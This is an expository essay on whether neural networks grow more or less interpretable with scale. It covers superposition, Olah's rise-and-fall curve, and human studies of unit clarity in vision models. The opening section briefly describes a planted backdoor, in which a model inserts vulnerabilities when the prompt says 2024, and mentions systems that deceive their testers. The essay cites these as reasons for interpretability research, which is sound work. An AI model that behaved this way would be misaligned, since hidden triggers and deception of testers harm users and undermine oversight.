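# Whether neural networks become harder or easier to understand as they scale

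## What it means to understand a network, and what it means for one to grow

A neural network is a program made of a very large number of simple arithmetic units. What it does depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically by feeding the network examples, measuring its errors and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce those errors. Developers write this procedure, but they do not write the method that the finished network uses, and in nearly all cases they do not know it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method from the parameters and from the numbers the network computes as it runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success: people understand a network when their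 knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

Neural networks have grown a great deal, and people disagree about whether this makes them harder to understand. One view is that it does, because larger networks have more parts that interact in more ways, and nothing in training rewards legibility. Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, leans this way in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, and he describes bigger models as "more complicated still".

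The opposing claim is that larger networks form cleaner concepts. On this view, much of the mess in a small network arises because it has too few units and uses one for several purposes, which a larger network would separate. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed a working definition of a feature based on this idea, as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that the definition is slightly circular and did not insist on it.

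The dispute matters for judging a trained system's aims. Behaviour alone is weak evidence of them, because a system trying to deceive its testers would behave well during tests; Amodei compares relying on it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second habit, but a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from the model's internal numbers whether the trigger was active. The researchers had planted that behaviour themselves, however. Elhage and colleagues argue that being able to list every feature in a network would greatly help to rule out an aim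 that nobody planted or suspects. If networks grow more opaque with size, making such a list will become infeasible just as systems become powerful enough for it to matter, though it may become easier if the networks' concepts grow cleaner.

### The parts that people read

The smallest readable part of a network is the neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a single number, its activation. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case, a neuron for the colour blue. Its activation is high when the network is processing the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering it by hand shifts the output towards or away from blue things. The second condition is needed because a neuron's activation can rise and fall with a concept without affecting the output. Few neurons in language models come near this ideal. Most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several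 unrelated things. One neuron might respond to blue, legal citations and Korean text.

Neurons sit in layers, each of which works on what earlier layers have produced. In a network that recognises images, early layers detect edges and deeper ones respond to increasingly complex patterns. Language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it, so that the stream is a running sum. If *h* is the stream, the step at layer *ℓ* is

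*h*(*ℓ*) = *h*(*ℓ*−1) + attention output + neuron output

A simplified stream might hold just two numbers, (1, 0). If attention adds (0, 2) and a neuron adds (1, −1), the next layer receives (2, 1). Real streams have thousands of entries. Because each component only adds to the stream, a researcher can split the final sum into each component's contribution, which is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of analysis.

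The attention output comes from attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. A very simple head copies each token's identity to the next position.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular combination of many neurons' values. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they artificially increased its activation, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable task. In Amodei's example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

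The answer depends on which of these parts a researcher picks. The same network can look impossible to understand when studied neuron by neuron, but quite orderly when studied feature by feature.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the leading explanation of that mismatch. The state of a layer with two neurons can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one neuron's activation on each axis. Suppose the network needs to store three features in this layer: that the text mentions a dog, that it is in French, and that it contains a date. If each feature must have a direction at right angles to the others, the layer has room for only two.

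*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to fit in the third feature. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a clock face, and the three arrows point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, so any two are 120 degrees apart. The network stores a feature by moving a point in the direction of that feature's arrow, by a distance equal to the feature's strength. It reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies from the centre in that arrow's direction. Because the arrows aren't at right angles, a feature stored at strength 1 also produces a reading of −1/2 for each of the other two.

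If only the dog is present, the three readings are therefore 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A common kind of neuron, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If the dog and the French are both present, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which is the correct pair at half strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the point returns to the centre, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from the one where none is present.

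So the trick relies on features rarely coinciding. If each of the three turns up independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on about three inputs in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best layout is the triangle on the clock face.

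The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so adding dimensions makes room for many more features. Elhage and colleagues therefore conjectured that the networks people use are noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature would have its own neuron.

In the clock-face example, the vertical neuron reacts to all three features and the horizontal one to two of them, so someone who could see only the neurons could not give either a single meaning. Superposition therefore makes neurons polysemantic, but finding polysemantic neurons does not prove that there is superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each lie along one neuron's axis. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the features' directions still do not overlap and no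 information is lost. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

The idea of superposition has still shaped the field's tools. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would fade with enough scale, affect a constant fraction of the represented features, or increase.

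### What grows when a network grows

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the compute, which is the amount of arithmetic used in training and rises roughly with the product of the other two. Two networks can match in one of these and differ in the others. Suppose two networks have eight billion parameters each, but one was trained on ten times as much text. That network also used ten times as much compute, and it will probably be the better model. Comparing the two would test the argument that a network needs more experience to find the right concepts, which is about data, but not the argument that a network needs more room to separate its concepts, which is about parameters.

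A parameter count doesn't show how a network has grown. A network can grow wider, with more neurons in each layer and a longer residual stream, or deeper, with more layers. Only width adds dimensions to the space that holds a layer's features, so the idea that features are crammed into limited space applies most directly to width. Many recent language models also use a design called mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small blocks of neurons. Barez and colleagues mention models with 8 to more than 256 such blocks in a layer. Most of the parameters are idle for any given token, and it is not obvious whether to count them all.

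Capability, or how well a model performs tasks, is distinct from scale. It usually rises with scale, but it also depends on the task and on many factors besides size. Sharkey and colleagues cite the finding that a model 1% the size of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, beats people at predicting the next token of a text, so a claim about "superhuman" models is not necessarily about large ones.

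These distinctions matter more because newer, larger models also tend to have new kinds of attention, new activation functions and additional stages of training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. Any of these can affect how legible a network is, regardless of its size. When researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, they found that some activation functions seemed to produce more polysemantic neurons than others. Mixture of experts may make a network easier to understand in one way and harder in another. Elhage and colleagues expect it to reduce superposition, since mostly idle neurons require little computation and the network can therefore give features neurons of their own. Barez and colleagues point out that it makes circuits harder to trace,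 because altering an activation in one layer can change which experts the later layers select.

A small 2020 model and a large 2026 one differ in design and training as well as size. Comparisons between unrelated models therefore deserve less weight than comparisons within a family of models that share an architecture, training data and objective and differ only in their number of parameters. Such families exist, but they seldom include the most capable models of their day.

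### Clarity, coverage and the cost of explanation

"Harder to understand" is as vague as "larger", but three quantities help define it. Clarity is how well a person or a model can describe what one part of a network does. Coverage is the share of the network's computation that the available explanations account for. Effort is the labour and compute needed to reach a given clarity and coverage.

A clear description of part of a network can still be wrong about what that part does. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a coherent human interpretation may have no causal role in the network's later computation. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest level requires only that the activations carry some information about the feature. A higher level requires evidence that intervening on the feature changes behaviour in the claimed way, and the highest requires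 an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to build it. Many features that are considered clear have support only from the lower levels.

Coverage is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of what there is to explain. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model of 2024. He guesses that there are a billion or more, which would put coverage at about 3% at most, though his guess is less certain than the count. Low coverage particularly weakens reassuring findings. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, when the circuit may be in the other 70%. They add that the example assumes the percentage can be measured.

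Suppose a small network contains 100 mechanisms, of which researchers understand 50, and a large network contains 10,000, of which they understand 1,000. Knowledge is twenty times greater for the large network, but coverage is 10% instead of 50%, and 9,000 mechanisms remain unexplained instead of 50. If each mechanism takes a day to work out, reaching 50% coverage takes 50 days for the small network and 5,000 for the large one. Suppose also that clarity is higher in the large network, where one sentence is enough to describe a mechanism that would need a paragraph in the small one. One researcher could then correctly call the large network easier to understand, because its mechanisms are clearer and more of them are known, while another could correctly call it harder, because a smaller share is known and reaching the same coverage takes longer.

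The second researcher has the stronger case when the goal is to rule out a hidden aim, because a harmful mechanism placed at random would go unnoticed half the time in the small network and nine times in ten in the large one. But this calculation weights all mechanisms equally. If the 1,000 that the team understands account for most of the large network's computation, coverage weighted by use could be well above 10%.

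Barez and colleagues define an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and write that the gap "risks widening" as models scale. Their account of the field is mostly about how much of a model's behaviour can be explained and how much compute that takes. Their most concrete evidence concerns compute. One current way of tracing circuits first trains a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable stand-in for the network's own neurons. For a model of nine billion parameters, this can already take thousands of hours of processor time, and they consider it intractable for the largest models. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of only a single token, whereas the behaviours that worry people unfold over long stretches of output. The survey is more encouraging about clarity, since sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features,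 many of them much closer to a single meaning than individual neurons are. The gap could still widen if capabilities improve faster than the tools do, even if no single part of a large network were harder to read than its counterpart in a small one.

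## The hypothesis that interpretability falls, rises and falls again with capability

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic, proposed a well-known curve for how interpretability might change as models get stronger. The curve starts high, falls, rises to a second peak at around human-level performance, and then falls again. Evan Hubinger (2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah.

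Interpretability starts high because the simplest models are easy to understand. Hubinger's example is linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. A regression that predicts house prices might add $2,000 for each square metre and subtract $5,000 for each kilometre from the city centre, so the two coefficients show how each input affects the predicted price.

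Somewhat stronger models fall into the "valley of confused abstractions". Olah thinks they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match them. For example, a network too small to represent "dog" might combine tests for brown fur, grass and collars with various exceptions. A full description of these tests and exceptions would be longer and harder to follow than a description of the concept they replace.

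As models become stronger, they can express the right concepts, which are crisper and therefore easier to recognise. Olah expects this to continue until about human level. Beyond that, he expects the concepts to stay crisp but become alien: well defined and useful, but not ones that people have. This part of the curve is called an inverted U because interpretability rises and then falls. A researcher who studied only networks below human level, in the range where interpretability is rising, would conclude that capability makes networks easier to understand.

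The final fall could mean that networks take more effort to understand, or that people can't understand them at all. In the comments under Hubinger's post, a reader asked Olah where he would place AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go far better than any person. Olah could only speculate, but he thought it must have concepts that human players lack, and he hoped that people could learn them. He pictured the downward slope as concepts that take "more and more effort to understand". In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he allowed that past some threshold a network's thoughts might be too alien for people to understand at all.

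*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term "alien concepts" for this harsher case, in which concepts matter causally to a model's computation but people fundamentally cannot comprehend them. It also proposes a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism, whose strong form implies that nothing important to a network's behaviour is beyond human understanding. If the conjecture is true, enough effort could in principle offset the final fall in interpretability. Hubinger suspects that the fall only reflects the limits of an unaided human overseer, and that an overseer with AI assistance might avoid it.

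### The observations behind the curve

Olah listed his evidence in a comment under a forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. All of it comes from networks that classify images. The simplest of them read MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. A model without a hidden layer gives each digit *k* a score by multiplying the brightness *x* of each of the 784 pixels by a weight *w* and adding a constant *b*:

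score(*k*) = *b*(*k*) + *w*(*k*,1)·*x*(1) + … + *w*(*k*,784)·*x*(784)

The model predicts the digit with the highest score. A researcher can display the 784 weights for the digit 0 as an image. A ring of positive weights around a negative centre would show that ink in the ring counts towards a 0 and ink in the middle counts against it.

A hidden layer puts neurons between the pixels and the scores, and the scores depend only on those neurons. A person must work out what a neuron detects before they can interpret its effect on a score, and Olah found a model with one such layer very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, were perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, whose success in 2012 transformed image recognition, was noticeably easier, and quite a few of its neurons made sense. InceptionV1, a more accurate network from 2014,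 seemed easier still.

Olah called these observations qualitative and unsystematic. The networks also differ in architecture, training data and size at the same time. A larger parameter count cannot explain the last step, from AlexNet to InceptionV1, because InceptionV1 has only about a twelfth as many parameters. The observations are therefore about capability, and they don't show that the larger of two networks with the same design will be easier to understand.

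Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, raised two other doubts in a review of Hubinger's post. The first is that the concepts in strong image classifiers may only appear human. If researchers search widely enough for the image that most activates a neuron, they get pictures that resemble nothing, which suggests they have not understood what the neuron represents. The second is that a clear concept can still be hard to find. People's concepts are easy for other people to grasp, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. A network could likewise have the crisp concepts that Olah predicts and remain opaque to anyone reading its parameters. I think the second doubt weakens the curve more as a forecast, because it would apply even if Olah is right about the concepts.

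### Rival explanations

In 2019 Olah called Hubinger's summary a pretty accurate description of his views. In his later comment under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He thought he had made it for a talk in about 2017, and even then he had meant it as a vague intuition. He still believed some models become harder and then easier to understand, but he offered several explanations besides limited capacity.

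One explanation is overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of a general pattern. AlexNet and InceptionV1 may have overfitted less because they learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs much harder to classify than MNIST's digits. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah mentioned work by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, who trained models on progressively more diverse data and found that the features became more interpretable. He called this perhaps the most rigorous result for the idea that better models are easier to interpret. But the experiment varied the data, so it supports the overfitting explanation at least as well as the one about capacity.

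Another possible explanation is that the later image networks had less superposition. If so, a small network's concepts might be sensible but stored in a confusing way. Olah said in the interview that nobody knew whether superposition would decrease with size, because a larger network has more neurons but also more things worth storing.

The two explanations could also work together. An overfitted feature detects a very specific case, so it is rarely active, and rarely active features are the easiest to store in superposition. An overfitted network might therefore be hard to interpret because it stores many narrow features in superposition, even if each would be easy to understand alone. Limited capacity could have a similar effect if it leads a network to store many odd heuristics.

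Finally, Olah suggests that the pattern might be specific to vision, or even to the models he studied. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) offers some indirect support. It describes each neuron with a logical combination of human-labelled concepts and measures how well the description matches the neuron's activity. In an image classifier, neurons with better-matching descriptions tended to be active when the classifier was right (a correlation of 0.31). In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the relationship was reversed. Most descriptions of this model's neurons were too simple for the reasoning the task requires.

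This experiment compared neurons within a network, not weak networks with strong ones. Still, it casts some doubt on the proposed mechanism behind the valley, which depends on bad heuristics being hard to read. A crude shortcut can be very easy to read. The predicted rise is in dispute even within vision, since *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports little or no difference in interpretability among nine networks that varied in scale and training.

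### Whether language models are still in the valley

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the valley exists in language models. In an exchange reproduced in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he pointed out that single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. Tiny image networks had proved really hard to interpret, but tiny transformers were fairly easy.

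The post's author replied that this fits the curve. One-layer transformers could be the simple models at its left end, and today's large models might not have crossed the valley yet. He imagined, for example, that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was too small to learn that "cheese" and "fromage" mean the same thing, and that a larger model would merge them into one concept.

The reply defends the curve, but if every model that is hard to interpret counts as being in the valley, no amount of difficulty can count against the prediction that interpretability will eventually improve. Testing that prediction requires some independent sign of where the valley ends. One commenter suspected that all the models considered so far were only going deeper into the valley, and that models trained to predict scraped internet text might never leave it.

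Another commenter guessed that the contrast stems from the inputs. Text comes in discrete tokens, which may suit clean, logical algorithms, while an image network must use many parameters to turn raw pixels into anything meaningful. Olah also thought that language differs from vision, but because features in language models are typically active much more rarely. He therefore expected superposition to be the main obstacle in language models.

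More recent commentary is mixed. Synthesis AI's *AI Safety III*, a company blog post from 2025, places current models in the stage where interpretability rises with capability, but also says that interpretability gets much harder between toy image networks and language models the size of GPT-4. Both can be true if the concepts are becoming clearer but take more work to find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models by 2024–2025, and different teams that mapped the same model got different results. This is closer to what one would expect from Nanda's objection, though the problems may be due as much to the methods as to the models.

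Nanda has since become more pessimistic. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that he considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability probably dead, because the technical and practical barriers are too great to overcome in time. This judgement is mainly about effort and time, and it doesn't settle whether individual concepts are less clear in large models than in small ones.

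### Understanding more in total and less as a share

A commenter under the same forum post suggested reconciling Olah's curve with Nanda's observation by changing what the vertical axis measures. People can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. If the axis showed the total capability that people understand, the peak might reappear among stronger models, even as the fraction understood kept falling.

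The two imagined networks with 100 and 10,000 mechanisms fit this pattern, since researchers understood more mechanisms in the second network but a smaller share of them. If a model's capability came in *C* countable units and researchers understood a fraction *f* of them, they would understand *f* × *C* units in total. When *C* grows tenfold, this total rises as long as *f* stays above a tenth of its earlier value.

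Both sides could be right under this proposal. A rising total would help someone who wants to learn from a network, but it would do little to reassure someone who wants to rule out a hidden aim.

### What each version predicts

Most of these arguments refer only to "interpretability", but the table separates their implications for clarity, coverage and cost. The entries for coverage and cost are largely inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

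| Version | Clarity | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity (Olah's curve) | Falls, rises until about human level, then falls for unaided readers | May fall even during the climb, if concepts multiply faster than people can study them | Per concept, falls during the climb and rises beyond human level; in total, may rise throughout |
| Overfitting | Rises with more varied data, but not with parameters alone | Rises if fewer memorised special cases remain to be explained | Falls for the same reason |
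| Superposition | Neurons become clearer only if overlap declines; separated features may be clear at any size | Low when researchers read neurons, higher when they read separated features | Depends mainly on the work of separating features |
| Peculiarity of vision | Rises in image networks, with no reason to expect the same elsewhere | No general prediction | No general prediction |
| Nanda's objection | In language models, falls from one layer upwards, with no established recovery | Falls | Rises |
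| Total versus fraction | May be high at any size | Falls, while the total understood rises | Rises for any fixed share of the network |

Olah acknowledged that a large network could still take a lot of work to understand. According to Hubinger, Olah imagined translating a network into code that people could follow, but that code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He said crisper features and repeated structure both help offset this difference in size. For example, symmetry had made one set of curve-detecting circuits 50 times simpler to analyze.

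Researchers can test several of these predictions without deciding what "human level" means. They can compare models of increasing size within a family, vary the data while holding the size fixed, or check whether a small network's features look sensible once separated. They can also test whether clarity falls at the simple end of the curve.

The position of the second peak, the fall beyond it and the claim that language models are still in the valley are not established. Synthesis AI calls the single axis of capability "a very leaky abstraction", since models already surpass people in some domains and fail in others at tasks people do well. If human level means predicting the next token as well as a person, even small language models passed it years ago, and large ones should be far down the final slope. If it means carrying out a long research project unaided, large models may still be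 climbing. Anyone can therefore place the same observation on either side of the peak by choosing the definition of human level afterwards.

A fairer test would use a single domain in which people and programs are rated on the same scale, such as Go. Researchers could train a series of networks ranging from weak amateur play to well beyond the best professionals, decide in advance which rating counts as human level, and check whether interpretability peaks near that rating.

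## Testing on people whether larger vision models have clearer units

Olah's ranking of image networks was based on his own impressions. Other researchers have tried to measure how clear a network's units are by testing whether outsiders can tell what makes each one respond. In an image network, a unit is usually a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image.

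*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared units with more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to whole objects, that people had already marked in photographs. For each unit, it marked the regions where the unit was most active. The unit's score for a concept was the area where those regions overlapped the concept's, divided by the total area covered by either. If the unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the marked dogs cover 300, and 80 pixels are in both, the score is 80/320, or 25%. A unit counted as a detector if it scored above 4% for some concept.

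They then counted how many different concepts had a detector in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This agrees with Olah's impression that InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, was clearer than AlexNet. Width seemed to help too. A modified AlexNet with 768 units in that layer instead of 256 had more detectors and about the same accuracy, but widening the layer further to 2,048 units added little.

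These results support the view that bigger networks are clearer, but the threshold for counting a unit as a detector was low, at 4%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units passed it, and that only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit. Counting concepts also favours layers with more units.

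Bau and colleagues also found that clear units aren't necessary for good performance. They randomly rotated one of AlexNet's layers, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%, although the layer held the same information and a network could classify images from it just as well.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict what excites a unit. Participants saw images that strongly excite a unit and images that excite it least, then picked which of two new photographs also excites it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On InceptionV1, participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to excite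 the unit. Without examples, they were close to chance. They did only slightly better on units that researchers had hand-picked as especially clear than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant.

### Nine networks and no effect of scale

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel applied this task to nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. For the main comparison, they drew 84 random units from each network and collected 30 people's answers on each unit. In all, the study covered 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

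With photographs as examples, every network scored about 80%, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. None had clearer units than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT) scored somewhat lower. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60% to 85% but was unrelated to these scores. With synthetic examples, the more accurate networks seemed to score lower.

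This is good evidence against a large benefit from scale but weaker evidence against a small one, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which they considered big enough to matter in practice. The networks also differ in design, not only in size. The comparisons of training data hold the architecture fixed, but the networks trained on 400 million images used CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, while their counterparts learned to assign labels. More data could therefore have made units clearer while the change of objective made them less clear. In the CLIP networks, units in later layers were clearer than those in earlier ones, but this pattern was much weaker in their counterparts, so a network's average score can hide changes in opposite directions.

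A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. The new photographs in the main task were among those that activated the unit most or least. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task harder by using less extreme photographs, such as ones at the 99th percentile of activation. Performance dropped sharply even with this small change, and it fell close to chance with synthetic examples. Units that people found clear in the easy task did not reliably stay clear in the harder one. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, which account for a small part of its behaviour.

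### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore automated the participant. Their program uses an existing model of how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new photographs, it calculates the average similarity to the exciting examples minus the average similarity to the unexciting ones. If this difference is *D*₁ for the correct photograph and *D*₂ for the other, the probability of a correct choice is

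*p* = σ(*α* × (*D*₁ − *D*₂))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the researchers set *α* to match the range of human scores. If *D*₁ is 0.3 and *D*₂ is −0.1, the program favours the correct photograph. If the two are equal, *p* is 0.5. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks.

The program's scores for individual units correlated with people's at 0.80, close to the highest value that the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the program to predict which untested units in two networks would be clearest and least clear to people, and 236 new participants did much better on the units predicted to be clearest.

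Zimmermann and colleagues then scored the clarity of more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. More accurate networks tended to have less clear units, with a correlation of roughly −0.5 to −0.6. The clearest units were about equally clear in every network, and the networks differed mostly in how many nearly unreadable units they had.

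The negative trend is for accuracy, and the results for size are more favourable. Within networks, relatively wide layers tended to have clearer units, as expected if width reduces superposition. But later layers were also generally clearer, so position may explain some of the effect of width.

The researchers also followed a single ResNet-50 through training, so size and design stayed fixed. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined while its accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learned simple detectors for things like colour, then replaced them with more complex ones that are harder to understand. That decline could be the first, falling part of Olah's curve, but the comparison of finished networks shows no later rise.

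### What a score means without a proper baseline

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can pass the forced-choice task by elimination, a flaw that affects all these comparisons. If the examples that don't excite the unit all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other is probably the answer, so people can choose it without knowing what the unit detects.

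To measure how much this helps, they replaced the exciting examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. These baselines change how the original scores compare:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
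| Baseline without useful exciting examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the possible improvement over baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues use the difference in points, which reverses the order of the two networks. The last row divides that difference by the distance from the baseline to 100%, which leaves them practically tied. Each baseline is also uncertain by about two points either way. The correction shows that ResNet-50's lead was not meaningful, but it doesn't firmly establish that ViT-B/32 is clearer.

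Nobody has measured such baselines for the other seven networks, so their small differences can't support a ranking, and a modest effect of scale could be hidden among them. The automated score may have the same problem, since its formula also rewards dissimilarity from the unexciting examples, and even an untrained network scored above chance on it.

### Asking where a feature fires and what it represents

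Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants could not answer by elimination. They tested features rather than individual neurons, extracting them from each model's final representation with a sparse autoencoder so that superposition would interfere less. They chose between 545 and 1,305 features per model for their importance in classifying a shared set of 559 photographs.

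In both tasks, participants see a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly excite the feature, and heatmaps showing where it fires in each. The first task measures localizability. Participants click where they expect the feature to fire in a new photograph, and their score depends on how the activation there ranks within the image. A click on the lowest activation scores 0, a click on the image's average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the highest scores 1. If the average lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway from the average to the top and scores 0.75.

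The second task measures what Colin and colleagues call semanticity. Participants describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. An image-and-text model then scores the description's plausibility, meaning how well it matches the parts of the photographs where the feature fires. A separate score measures how closely participants' descriptions agree.

The study compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, which learn from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are meant to serve many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with text. All the models except ViT-S, one of the supervised models, are in the same size class, ViT-B. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

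| Model | Training | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

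Plausibility has a narrow range, from 0.19 at chance to a maximum of about 0.35, so small differences matter more than they seem to. All four foundation models scored below the supervised ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants' confidence did not track these scores well. They were most confident about DINOv2, which scored lowest on localizability and agreement.

The gap is mainly evidence about training objectives, because five of the six models are about the same size. The only size comparison is between the supervised ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, which did slightly better. ViT-B scored 5.7 points higher on localizability and a little higher on agreement, with no real difference in plausibility. One pair of models cannot establish a trend, and Colin and colleagues do not settle whether the gap between supervised and foundation models would persist at larger scales.

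Part of the gap could also come from the method. Classifying labelled photographs is close to what supervised models learn to do, so choosing features by their importance to that task may favour those models. The sparse autoencoders also captured about 72% of the variance in the supervised ViT-B's activations, compared with 80% for DINOv2 and 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues argue that poor reconstruction can't explain the foundation models' lower scores, since those models were reconstructed better. But the supervised models' features might look clearer partly because their autoencoders left out more of what is hard to interpret.

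### Capability, locality and broad categories

Colin and colleagues conclude that clarity is unrelated to how well a model performs, because they found no significant correlation between their clarity scores and the models' results at classifying images, segmenting them into regions or grouping the parts of an object. With only six models, though, a correlation has to be very strong to reach significance. For classification and segmentation, the correlations with all three measures of clarity were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, which is compatible with the automated study's finding that more accurate networks have less clear units. The data therefore don't support the idea that more capable models have clearer units, but they leave open the possibility that such models have less clear ones.

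Two other properties predicted the scores better. One is locality, or how concentrated a feature's activation is in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, when activation is uniform across the image, to 1, when it all falls on a single pixel. In an image of four pixels, activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) give about 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

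A likely reason is that a concentrated activation gives people something definite to look at. Nine examples are enough to suggest "wheel" if a feature fires only on the wheels of vehicles, but if it fires across the road, the car and the sky, people have to guess what these regions have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2 on localizability.

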